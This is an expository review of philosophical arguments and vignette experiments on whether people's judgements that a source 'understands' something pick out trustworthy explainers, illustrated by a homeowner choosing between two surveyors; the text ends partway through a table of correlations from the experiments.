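# Do people's judgements of who understands identify trustworthy explainers?

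## What it means to credit a source with understanding, and to be right about it

People get many of their explanations from others, and they often have to choose between explainers they cannot check. Suppose a homeowner finds a damp patch on a wall and calls in two surveyors. One says that groundwater is rising through the brickwork because the waterproof layer near the base of the wall has failed. The other says that the damp is condensation, caused by moisture from cooking and washing in a warm room settling on a cold wall. Groundwater would require an expensive chemical treatment, while condensation would require an extractor fan. Both explanations are coherent. The homeowner has no instruments and no training in building, so ends up asking which surveyor seems to understand damp.

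An attribution of understanding is a person's judgement that some source, human or machine, understands something. Such judgements often go with deference, which means accepting a source's answer, or choosing to consult it, instead of working the matter out oneself. Philosophers discuss both in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and psychologists study them by experiment. The practical question is how well these judgements identify sources that deserve deference. People may well defer to sources they credit with understanding, but that does not show that they are right to do so.

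### Knowing why and understanding why

*Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) quotes a story by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard that shows what "understands" adds to "knows". A house burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner's young son asks why, and his father tells him. The boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Still, he can give the correct reason if a teacher asks him why the house burned down, and if a second teacher then asks the first whether the boy knows why, the first will naturally say yes. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why his house burned down but does not understand why.

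Knowledge-why, on this usage, is knowing the correct reason for something, possibly without being able to say more. Understanding-why is grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and answer further questions about it. The philosopher Alison Hills has tried to define the difference through a set of abilities, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and put it in their own words. They can also infer the outcome from the reason and the reason from the outcome, and do the same in similar cases. The boy lacks most of these abilities. If he were told that the same electrician wired the house next door, he would have no basis for judging whether that house is safe.

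Some philosophers resist the conclusion. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Stephen Grimm retells the story with a fire chief giving the boy the news. Grimm points out that the boy may not grasp the sentence about wiring well enough to believe it, in which case he does not know why the house burned down. In his main reply, Grimm keeps the old view that understanding is knowledge of causes, but argues that there are two ways to have such knowledge. One can accept a true sentence about the cause on good authority, as the boy does, or see how the effect depended on the cause and how things would have gone without it. In his view, only someone who sees this dependence understands. Paulina Sliwa goes further and holds that ordinary knowledge of the relevant facts is enough for understanding.

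For someone choosing whom to consult, this dispute matters less than it might seem. The fire chief and the boy give the same true answer to "Why did the house burn down?", so a listener has to ask a further question to tell them apart. Explanatory depth is how far a source can go on explaining the causes and mechanisms behind its first answer when asked. Wilkenfeld and colleagues found that people demand more of it before they will say someone "understands" than before they will say someone "knows". How much is enough probably depends on the occasion. The philosopher Michael Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, observes that a person might count as a good explainer in a third-grade classroom but not at a meeting of experts.

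Most philosophers hold that understanding-why requires truth. Someone who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down, however much they can say about arson. Likewise, if the damp in the wall has a single cause, one of the two surveyors does not understand why this wall is damp, though that surveyor may still understand damp very well in general.

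### Four things that are easy to confuse

When people say of an explanation that "she really understands it" or "now I understand", they may have any of several things in mind:

- the source's real competence in the matter;
- the quality of the particular explanation that the source has given;
- the listener's sense of understanding, which is the listener's own feeling that the explanation has made the matter clear;
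- the listener's attribution of understanding to the source.

The listener is directly aware only of the feeling and the attribution, and has to infer competence and quality from whatever signs are available. This inference can fail because any of the four can occur without the others.

The boy who repeats his father's sentence gives a correct but thin explanation without being competent. A person can also be competent without having an explanation that anyone else can use. Hannon imagines Barney, who can neither speak nor write but saw how the milk got onto the floor. Barney understands why the milk is there but cannot tell anyone. Hannon answers that Barney can at least explain it to himself. This may save the link between understanding and having an explanation, but it does not help anyone else understand what happened. Teachers face a milder form of the problem. In an example from the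 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone who understands how type 2 diabetes works may explain it to a class and find that the students still do not understand. The philosopher Myles Burnyeat thought that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer in the way that knowledge does. Others reply that it passes easily once the hearer has the right concepts. For example, a colleague who hears "traffic" understands at once why someone is late. If they are right, the quality of an explanation depends partly on the listener.

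The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to an explanation's quality, which has long worried philosophers of science. Carl Hempel warned in the 1960s that an explanation can resolve a questioner's perplexity and still be scientifically worthless because it makes no testable claim. Hannon gives the example of a street psychic who tells a man that his marriage is struggling because his wife has a conflicting zodiac sign. If the man believes in astrology, he will feel that he understands. An accurate explanation may also fail to produce that feeling. Henk de Regt therefore treats the feeling as neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil argues that people misjudge even their own understanding. They think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but they are often badly mistaken.

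Feeling that one understands is also different from thinking that the speaker does. A student can leave a physics lecture lost but sure that the lecturer understands physics, or easily follow a neighbour's theory about the local council and think the neighbour doesn't understand the council at all. In other cases, the feeling may well lead people to credit the speaker with understanding. If the homeowner credits the condensation surveyor because that explanation "clicked", the feeling is evidence about the surveyor only to the extent that competent surveyors produce it more often than incompetent ones.

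### What a trustworthy explainer needs besides understanding

A trustworthy explainer is a source whose explanations are accurate, useful to the listener and honest, including about what the source does not know. Understanding helps mainly with accuracy. A surveyor who understands damp thoroughly may still recommend an unnecessary chemical treatment because the firm sells it, and that understanding makes the false explanation harder to catch. An honest surveyor may explain damp in terms of dew points and vapour pressure that give the homeowner nothing to act on. Another may be honest and clear about damp, then answer a question about rot in the roof timbers with the same assurance but no knowledge. Candour about limits matters because listeners carry their judgement of a source over from one question to the next. Wilkenfeld and colleagues propose that the purpose of crediting someone with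 understanding is to show people whom to consult on related problems.

So a listener can be right that a source understands and still be wrong to defer to it. It can also be a mistake to dismiss a source that does not understand. Pritchard's boy does not understand why the house burned down, but an insurance clerk who needs only a cause to enter on a form could get the right one from him. A clerk who turns him away for lack of understanding judges him accurately but loses a true answer. Whether a judgement about a source's understanding is accurate is therefore a separate question from whether it is a good guide to the source's explanations, and a person deciding whom to believe needs a good guide.

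Work on trust makes a similar distinction. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, rather than the common aim of more trust in general. She mentions the people who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff as a case of too much trust. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, applies the point to institutions, arguing that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. By the same standard, people who usually credit good explainers with understanding are not judging well if they credit bad ones just as readily.

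### Hits, false alarms and predictive value

Three quantities make the standard exact. The hit rate is the share of trustworthy explainers that people credit with understanding, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untrustworthy explainers that they credit. The predictive value is the share of credited sources that are trustworthy. A listener who has decided that a source understands needs to know the predictive value, because it gives the chance that the source is trustworthy.

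Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 sources are trustworthy. With a hit rate of 80%, people credit 48 of them, and with a false-alarm rate of 30%, they also credit 12 of the 40 untrustworthy sources. So 48 of the 60 credited sources are trustworthy, a predictive value of 80%, compared with 60% for a random pick. If the untrustworthy sources learn to sound trustworthy and the false-alarm rate rises to 70%, people still credit 48 trustworthy sources but also credit 28 untrustworthy ones. The predictive value falls to 48 in 76, or 63%, only slightly better than a random pick.

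The hit rate is the same 80% in both cases. An experimenter who showed people only good explainers would see no change at all.

The mix of sources matters as well. If only 20 of the 100 are trustworthy, and people judge as well as they did at the start, they credit 16 trustworthy sources and 24 untrustworthy ones. Most of the sources they credit are untrustworthy, even though a credited source is twice as likely to be trustworthy as one picked at random.

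| Invented case (hit rate 80% throughout) | Good sources credited | Bad sources credited | Predictive value | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 trustworthy, false-alarm rate 30% | 48 | 12 | 80% | 60% |
| 60 of 100 trustworthy, false-alarm rate 70% | 48 | 28 | 63% | 60% |
| 20 of 100 trustworthy, false-alarm rate 30% | 16 | 24 | 40% | 20% |

In general, if p is the share of trustworthy sources, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the predictive value is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). Equivalently, the odds that a credited source is trustworthy are h/f times the odds for all sources. This ratio is about 2.7 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. When h and f are equal, the judgement carries no information. If bad sources sound better than good ones, so that f exceeds h, a credited source is less likely to be trustworthy than one picked at random.

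The same numbers apply to the homeowner if one surveyor is trustworthy and the other is not. If the homeowner follows whichever surveyor seems to understand, and tosses a coin when both do or neither does, the chance of choosing the trustworthy one is ½ + ½(h − f). This is 75% with the lower false-alarm rate and 55% with the higher. Real judgements are less clear-cut, since people looking for advice or a teacher also say that one source understands better than another. But such a ranking also helps only if trustworthy sources tend to rank above untrustworthy ones.

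False-alarm rates may rise where something is at stake. *Which comes first*, a column on trust, points out that the untrustworthy have to pretend to be trustworthy, so they withhold evidence, fiddle it or bury it in publicity. The column otherwise gives a fairly optimistic account of people's ability to place trust in everyday life, where they know enough, or can find out enough, to tell who deserves it. That may be true of a regular babysitter or a local garage, but it is less reassuring for someone with a damp wall who has to choose between two surveyors they have never met.

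Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether people choose sources by judging who understands. Hannon thinks the purpose of the concept of understanding is to pick out good explainers, and researchers can test whether people use it that way by checking whether they consult the sources they credit with understanding. The second is whether choosing this way leads people to good sources. To answer that, researchers need a sample that includes both good and bad explainers, and a measure of accuracy and usefulness that doesn't depend on the listeners' opinions.

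## Philosophical arguments for and against trusting these judgements

The view that people use "understands" to pick out good explainers grew out of an earlier view about "knows". In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig argued that people have a concept of knowledge because they depend on one another for information and need a way to tell one another whom to ask. When people say that someone knows when the last bus leaves, they are recommending that person as a source. Hannon similarly claims that saying someone understands why the buses are late is a way of recommending them as a source of explanations.

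The two recommendations meet different needs. In one of Hannon's examples, someone looking for Yankee Stadium only needs a passer-by who knows where it is. Someone who wants to stop a wall from getting damp again needs a source who can also explain why it gets damp.

### How Hannon argues for the claim

Hannon studies understanding by asking what people use the concept for, an approach he calls function-first epistemology, whereas philosophers have mostly tried to define it. He first proposes a purpose for the concept that fits the facts of human life. People want explanations out of curiosity and because explanations help them predict and control events, but nobody can work out everything alone. So they have a use for a word that marks those who can explain things, and Hannon proposes that "understands" is that word. He then works out when it would make sense to apply a word with this purpose,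 and compares the result with how people actually talk. A bad mismatch counts against the proposal unless something else accounts for it.

Hannon refines his proposal about the purpose of the word "understands" in response to several cases. A street psychic who blames a failing marriage on the stars offers an explanation, so if the word applied to anyone who can explain, it would apply to the psychic too. Hannon therefore narrows its purpose to marking *good* explainers. This also gives him a reason to think that understanding requires truth, since a word that applied equally to people with false explanations would not help anyone find good explainers.

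The philosopher Peter Lipton gives a harder case. Two boxers, Able and Baker, are in a rigged fight. Baker, much the better boxer, is supposed to go down in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton thinks that someone who knows only about the plan has some understanding of why Able won. Hannon disagrees, because that person would say that Baker took a dive, which is false. Hannon seems right, but the case is hard for listeners to judge, because a person with inside information about the plan would probably sound much better informed than a spectator who just saw the punch.

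Hannon also considers people who can give a good explanation without understanding it. He imagines a presidential candidate who memorises a short, accurate speech about fossil fuels and climate change but does not know what greenhouse gases are. Hannon replies that a good explainer needs, besides a good explanation, abilities like those on Alison Hills's list and the ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. The candidate lacks these abilities, but people at a rally seldom get to ask the further questions that would show this.

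Barney poses the opposite problem, because he saw the milk spill but cannot tell anyone. Hannon further replies that communities have an interest in marking people who have good explanations, even if something currently stops them from sharing. He gives a similar reply about Robinson Crusoe, who understands many things on his island but has nobody to tell. He adds that people need to be able to declare themselves good explainers, because often nobody else can tell whether they are. That is true, but listeners who rely on such declarations take on the speakers' mistakes about their own understanding.

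Some people who understand a subject understand it better than others. Hannon leans towards the view that the standard for counting as understanding shifts with the occasion, but leaves open that it stays fixed and only people's willingness to say "understands" changes. Christoph Kelp defines the shifting standard more exactly, by how close someone comes to an ideal of complete and fully connected knowledge of the subject. Someone counts as understanding on a given occasion if they are close enough to that ideal to be likely to succeed at whatever tasks the occasion calls for. A householder may understand the boiler well enough to relight it, but not well enough to say why it keeps going out. On Kelp's account, a listener who correctly judges that someone understands enough for an easy task can therefore go wrong by relying on that judgement for a hard one.

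### Having a job and doing it well

Even if Hannon is right about what the concept is for, people may not apply it to the right individuals. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is still meant to detect smoke, but it won't. Hannon treats the concept's purpose and people's success in applying it as separate questions, and he thinks it an advantage of his method that philosophers can use it to ask how well people's practices meet their needs.

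One argument for trusting these judgements is that people would have stopped using the concept of understanding long ago if it had kept leading them to bad explainers. This argument has some force, but it supports only a modest conclusion. People would have reason to keep the concept if it did better than chance overall, and it could do so through easy cases alone. In a village, for example, people soon find out who understands sheep. The concept might still work poorly when strangers talk about things the listener will never be able to check, which is when people most need help.

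People also credit others with understanding for reasons unrelated to finding an explainer. Hannon compares concepts to hammers, which are made for driving nails but can also serve as paperweights. Catherine Elgin, whom he cites, points out that adults credit children with understanding partly as a courtesy. An adult may tell a girl who thinks sunlight is a flower's food that she has some understanding of photosynthesis, without recommending her as a source on plants.

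A correct judgement that someone understands a subject can also lead listeners to a poor explainer. The mildest example is an expert who cannot teach, though philosophers disagree about whether such a person is an expert. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a novice-oriented account, which defines an expert as someone with the capacity to help laypeople cognitively. Michel Croce prefers a research-oriented account, according to *What Do Experts Know*. If Croce is right, a brilliant engineer whom no client can follow is an expert, and clients are right to think that the engineer understands bridges, but they need to get their explanations from someone else.

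An expert who deceives is dangerous because the listener may come away satisfied with the explanation. Philosophers often tell laypeople to believe an expert unless they have reason to doubt the expert's sincerity. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what happens when all the experts might be biased or have interests that conflict with the layperson's, or when nobody can tell which of them do. He suggests that people are often, if not mostly, in this situation. Judging which experts understand the subject does not reveal which of them are biased or have conflicting interests.

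The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a case of the opposite kind. A schoolteacher believes on religious grounds that evolution did not happen, but she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and thinks it her duty to teach what the evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and Lackey argues that the children come to know this even though their teacher does not. Kareem Khalifa, another philosopher whom Hannon discusses, thinks that people cannot understand why something happened unless they believe a correct explanation of it. On his view, the teacher does not understand why humans are as they are. Yet the children could ask her many questions and get accurate answers, so someone who stopped consulting her after learning what she believes would lose a good source. If a child asks whether she believes the theory herself, she has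 to say no to be honest.

### Choosing between two experts

Listeners cannot observe understanding directly, so they need signs of it. Craig wrote of "indicator properties", features that an inquirer can detect in an informant and use to judge whether the informant will tell the truth. How well people choose depends on which signs they have and how good those signs are. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) examines this problem for a novice faced with two experts who disagree. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates had already wondered whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

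Goldman's novice has no opinions about the subject, or none they trust enough to use. A general policy of believing people doesn't help, because the experts contradict each other. John Hardwig concludes that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind. Goldman is less pessimistic and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use.

The most obvious evidence is the experts' own arguments, but these usually rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only a specialist can judge. The homeowner with a damp wall cannot check a claim about salt levels in the plaster, or whether the salt shows that the water came from the ground. But if the homeowner sees one surveyor answer every objection and the other never manage to, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the listener draws a conclusion about the speaker rather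 than about the wall. He also allows that quick, smooth answers may suggest mastery, but considers them much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give such answers without mastering the subject. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, warns that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in courtrooms.

A novice can also ask whether other experts agree. Goldman's objection is that agreement may come from copying. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. He shows this with a piece of probability theory. Let H be the claim that groundwater is rising through the wall, X the first surveyor's belief in H, and Y the second surveyor's belief in H. Learning X multiplies the odds of H by

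P(X given H) / P(X given not-H).

Learning Y as well multiplies them by

P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H).

Suppose the first surveyor diagnoses groundwater in 80% of the houses that have it and 20% of those that do not. The diagnosis then multiplies the odds of H by four, which raises a probability of 50% to 80%. If an equally good second surveyor inspects the wall independently and also diagnoses groundwater, the odds are multiplied by four again and the probability rises to 94%. If the second surveyor repeats whatever the first one says, the second ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if the second surveyor goes along with the first only some of the time, provided that this happens as often when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

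Agreement therefore helps only when the second expert would have had some chance of catching the first expert's mistake, for example by running a separate test or by checking the first expert's reasons for flaws. When experts divide into two camps, a small group of independent thinkers may deserve more weight than a large group who follow a few leaders. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. The principle can fail in practice if, for instance, followers tend to choose their gurus well, because the size of a guru's following then gives an outsider some evidence of the guru's reliability.

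Credentials raise the same problem, because a degree or licence records that other experts approved of someone's methods and beliefs. They are useful evidence of expertise if the people who award them are competent. Goldman cites a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that casts doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals, despite their qualifications.

Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of papers sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. By the same reasoning, the homeowner should be more wary of a surveyor whose firm sells the treatment they recommend. This evidence is less helpful when both experts have something to gain, or when a bias is common throughout a field.

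Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can judge them without knowing the right answers in advance, because some answers become easy to check later. In 2001 only astronomers could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what is wrong with a car can tell whether it runs after the repair. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right, when there were many possible answers, is probably not guessing. Once a novice has identified a few experts this way, their students and the people they recommend become more credible too. However, novices often cannot find out the record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how an expert witness has done in the past.

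A record of success has another weakness when the novice wants an explanation, because it mostly shows that someone gets good results, which is not quite the same as knowing why they happen. A doctor may prescribe a drug that works and give a mistaken account of how. If the homeowner fits an extractor fan and the wall dries out, that is decent evidence that the surveyor who diagnosed condensation was right, though a dry summer could also have dried the wall.

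Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". The outlook is worse for people who judge after a short conversation. They may know something about the surveyors' qualifications and interests, but they seldom know the surveyors' track records or how independent the surveyors' opinions are. Much of their evidence is how each surveyor talks.

### The feeling that an explanation is right

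Listeners also judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that this feeling is a poor guide to whether the explanation is true. Scientists and laypeople alike accept explanations partly because they feel right, but many false explanations have felt right to the people who gave them. Galen, a physician, attributed melancholy to black bile. Ptolemy thought it pointless to look for further causes of falling once it was clear to him that the earth lay at the centre of the universe. Copernicus was equally confident in rejecting the alternatives to a sun-centred universe, and although he was nearer the truth, his confidence was not the reason.

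Trout traces much of the feeling of understanding to two biases. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once you know how something turned out, that you had seen it coming. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When later asked to recall their estimates, people remembered them as more accurate than they had been, and after three to six months 84% showed the bias. This matters for explanation because people usually explain things after they know what happened. In a demonstration Trout describes, you tell a colleague that psychologists have found people more likely to help a stranger when many others are present. After the colleague explains why this is obvious, you reveal that the real finding was the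 opposite.

The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people to pick the most frequent cause of death in the United States and to give odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, or 99% certainty, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Other researchers have found that physicists and economists were overconfident when answering questions about their own fields.

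In these figures, people were far too sure of themselves, but their surest answers were still right more often than their less sure ones. So a feeling can be much too strong and still favour accurate explanations over inaccurate ones, which is what a homeowner choosing between two surveyors needs. The experiments also dealt with factual questions and remembered predictions. Trout sees no reason to think that answers to "why" questions are any different, but this is only a reasonable guess.

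His evidence about interviews is closer to the homeowner's situation. Hiring and admissions officers who talk to candidates in unstructured interviews predict their later performance less well than simple statistical rules that ignore the interviews. The interviews make the officers' predictions worse by adding a vivid but irrelevant impression. People who judge an expert in conversation may well make the same mistake. The comparison is limited because the homeowner can ask the surveyors directly about damp, while an admissions officer has to predict years of study from a conversation.

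Stephen Grimm has replied that the sense of understanding can be reliable under some conditions. He does not claim that it is infallible, and he has defended Trout against Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that people always know when they understand. Trout partly agrees with Grimm, since he allows that the feeling seems to track the truth when people already have a good theory. He then asks whether the feeling contributes anything in such cases, or whether the theory alone explains the accuracy. That may be a fair challenge to a philosopher of science, but a feeling that reliably followed from a good theory would still be useful to someone in a hurry, because consulting it is quicker than working through the theory.

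Feedback might also help. Trout mentions an experiment that eliminated overconfidence by giving people regular, specially prepared feedback on their performance, though he doubts that ordinary life offers anything like it. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) are more hopeful about such feelings. In *The Eureka Heuristic*, they propose that moments of insight help people choose the right solution to a problem. Their proposal concerns the value of people's own ideas. A person who solves a problem may already have relevant knowledge for the feeling to draw on, while a novice listening to a surveyor has very little. If the feeling depends on background knowledge, it will be least reliable for the people who most need an expert.

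### Clarity that someone has designed

The biases Trout describes would mislead people even if every speaker were sincere. Nguyen (2021), in *The seductions of clarity*, considers speakers who deliberately exploit the feeling of clarity. People cannot investigate every question to the end, and Nguyen suggests that they use their feelings to decide when they have thought enough. They keep going while they feel confused and stop when the matter seems clear. This habit is reasonable for people with limited time, but anyone who can produce a feeling of clarity can get listeners to stop before they find the flaws in an explanation.

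Nguyen looks at what real understanding feels like to explain how manipulators can produce a false sense of it. When people come to understand something, scattered facts suddenly fit together. Afterwards they can easily classify new cases, explain them and tell others about the connections. A manipulator needs to imitate these experiences only well enough to stop people from looking further. Manipulators also have an advantage over honest explainers because, without regard for the truth, they can leave out complications and make a story as satisfying as possible.

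Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's main example. A theory that a secret group controls the press and the universities gives believers a quick explanation for almost anything, including criticism of the theory. If its leader has predicted that journalists will call him a liar, it looks like confirmation when they do. Nguyen quotes a flat-earth filmmaker who said that the universe felt "more manageable" after his conversion.

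But clarity can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Nguyen once worked at a university that coded test scores under standard learning outcomes. A database then combined the scores into evidence that departments and the university were achieving their aims. Entering the scores made him feel that he could see how everything connected, although they were an imperfect guide to whether students had received a good education. He argues that such systems also affect how people judge sources, because listeners treat fluent explanation as a sign of expertise. People who use an institution's standard terms will seem fluent because everyone there is ready to understand those terms, while people with subtler things to say about teaching may seem confused in comparison.

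Trout's argument covers a person's confidence in an explanation, but not in whoever gave it. Nguyen describes how that confidence can spread to the explainer, so that a false explanation makes its author seem to understand.

The existing evidence supports parts of this account. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe statements that are familiar or printed in legible type, because these are easier to process. Relying on that ease is often sensible. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that it works well when people encounter more true statements than false ones, and that people can change how they use it when it misleads them. Mistakes about bridges get corrected because bad bridges fall down, but people get much less correction about morality or the causes of social problems, and a layperson cannot easily check a claim about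 the climate. Still, believing a single statement because it is easy to read is quite different from giving up an inquiry because a whole system of ideas feels clear. Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

He advises people to be suspicious of ideas that are too pleasant and effortless, just as they have learned to be wary of food that is a little too delicious. But good teachers also make things clear, so a listener who distrusts clarity will turn some of them away. Suspicion improves the predictive value of a judgement only if it leads listeners to reject a larger share of the bad explainers than of the good ones.

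### The case for vigilant listeners

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people are much harder to fool than all this suggests, because they have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They think dishonesty is a bigger threat than incompetence. Other people are mistaken no more often than we are, on average, but their interests differ from ours, and a speaker trying to influence someone does best to say whatever has the desired effect, true or not. If listeners had no defence, communication would often do them more harm than good. Yet people communicate constantly, which suggests that they adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average.

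The authors compare this with walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also track where others are going, usually without noticing, and become more alert when someone behaves oddly. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, and it makes ordinary trust possible.

Experiments by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues challenge this view because they seemed to show that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards, with effort. Gilbert's team showed participants statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When Uri Hasson and colleagues ran a similar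 experiment with statements whose falsehood would matter more to people, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. This is a good reply to the claim that people are gullible by nature, but it does not show that they are good at telling which sources to reject.

Kourken Michaelian has questioned the basic claims of the vigilance account. In reply, Sperber's *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013) maintains that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. If so, vigilance makes sources more honest as well as helping people choose among them. Potential liars would tell the truth because they expect listeners to catch them, so even a fairly careless listener would benefit from other people's vigilance.

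This argument may not reassure the homeowner much, because it is about averages across all communication, and most communication is about things like dinner and bus times, where mistakes soon come to light. Liars have less to fear when nobody will ever find out. A surveyor who sells an unnecessary treatment can expect the wall to dry out eventually anyway, and the customer may credit the treatment and recommend the firm. Vigilance can also fail for whole groups. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses a community of believers that keeps out dissenters, and suggests that its members have moved from their usual vigilance to a kind of recklessness. So Sperber and colleagues could be right about people in general while Nguyen is right about the explanations that people cannot check.

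### What would test these claims

Some of these disagreements are about concepts, so no experiment will settle them. Whether Barney understands why there is milk on the floor, or whether Lackey's teacher understands evolution, depends on what we should mean by "understands". But the claims that matter most to someone choosing an explainer are empirical.

Vignette experiments can test Hannon's claim about the purpose of the concept of understanding by asking people which characters in short stories they would consult. It would count against the claim if people used "understands" mainly as praise and then chose to consult someone else. Even results that clearly supported the claim would not show how good the chosen explainers are.

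Staged debates between real experts and well-coached impostors could test Goldman's point about argument. If listeners still favoured the experts when both sides spoke equally smoothly, the content of the exchange would be helping them, but not if they just followed the smoother speaker. Experiments on technical jargon are a simpler version of this test, since they change how an explanation sounds without making it better.

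Researchers could test Trout's view against Grimm's by giving true and false explanations of a subject to well-informed people and to novices, and asking how clear each explanation feels. Both philosophers could accept it if true explanations felt clearer only to the well informed. It would count strongly against Trout's view if true explanations felt clearer to novices as well.

Testing Nguyen's hypothesis requires a different measure. Researchers would have to make an explanation feel clearer without adding information, then let people ask further questions or look at more evidence. If he is right, people given the clearer version should stop inquiring sooner and think its author understands more. Sperber and colleagues' account suggests that listeners will become more careful when a speaker has something to gain by misleading them. The hardest test would use a subject in which listeners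 cannot check the answers, and speakers who earn money whenever a listener believes them.

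## Vignette experiments on when people say that someone understands

Wilkenfeld and colleagues ran four vignette experiments that bear on Hannon's claim about what the word "understands" is for. Each vignette described what a fictional character could and could not explain. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the character knew or understood why something happened. The participants were US adults paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

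In the first two experiments the team varied only how much the character could explain, and in the last two they also asked whether the character would be worth consulting.

### Richard, Edward and explanatory depth

In Experiment 1, participants read about Richard, who has learned some astronomy. General relativity explains certain oddities in Mercury's orbit. In one version, Richard has heard that relativity explains them but cannot answer any further questions about it, much like Pritchard's boy with the faulty wiring. In another, he has learned a great deal about both Mercury and relativity but has never connected the two, so he cannot say what explains the oddities. Some participants rated whether Richard "knows why" the orbit is odd, and others rated whether he "understands why".

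When Richard could not give the reason, participants credited him with little knowledge or understanding. When he could name the reason but nothing else, they gave him more credit, but rated his knowledge higher than his understanding. The researchers expected this pattern if people require more explanatory depth to say that someone "understands" than to say that he "knows".

Participants gave more credit to the Richard who had learned only a few things about astronomy. The other Richard had learned a lot and would surely be the better person to ask about most questions in physics. Participants were right that the learned Richard does not understand why Mercury's orbit is odd, but a correct judgement about one "why" question can favour the person who knows less about the field. This should worry anyone who hopes to use such judgements to find good sources. The researchers did not ask these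 participants whom they would consult, so the participants may have seen the difference between understanding Mercury's orbit and being a good source on physics.

In a third version, reported only in a footnote, Richard explained the oddities with a coherent set of false beliefs. Participants gave him very little credit for knowledge or understanding. They were right, but a narrator had told them what was true, and the homeowner listening to a confident and mistaken surveyor has no such help.

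In Experiment 2, 99 participants read about Edward, who learns over several days why the dinosaurs died out. On Monday he has never heard of any connection with an asteroid. On Tuesday he learns that an asteroid impact caused the extinction, but he cannot elaborate. Next he learns that debris blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing normally, but he still cannot say why other impacts caused no extinction, or why debris blocks sunlight more than clouds do. By the last stage he can explain all of this. After each stage, half the participants rated his knowledge and half rated his understanding.

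Greater depth raised both ratings from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. The ratings did not differ reliably on Monday, but at all three later stages participants rated Edward's knowledge higher than his understanding. This difference was small compared with the effect of depth. People also want depth before they say that someone "knows why", but somewhat less than they want before they say that someone "understands".

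### Eight people at a keyboard

Experiment 3 introduced deference. Each of the 65 participants read eight stories in random order. In each story, a different person accidentally leans on some keys and makes an X appear on a computer screen. Dillon, at the second of eight levels of depth, can say that leaning on "Alt" and "Z" produced the X. He does not realise that this probably happened only because a document-editing program was open. Damien, at the eighth level, has learned more than anyone else about the software and hardware involved, down to the physics.

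After each story, participants rated both the character's knowledge and the character's understanding of why the X appeared. They also rated how good a resource the character would be for three people:

- a game-show contestant who has to say how to make an X appear on a screen;
- someone with a technical problem with a computer;
- someone with a difficult problem in economics.

The researchers included economics to check whether participants just thought the characters with deeper explanations were cleverer. Most participants rated all eight characters the same on economics, so perceived general cleverness does not seem to explain the results.

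For each participant, the researchers then calculated how closely the ratings rose and fell together across the eight characters. A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings moved in perfect proportion, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they had no such relation. The table shows the average correlations, along with those from Experiment 4.

| Rating of the character's usefulness | Correlation with "knows why" | Correlation with "understands why" |
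|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: good source for the single fact | .865 | .864 |
| Experiment 3: good source on a computer problem | .678 | .735 |
| Experiment 4: could make the X appear | .868 | .853 |
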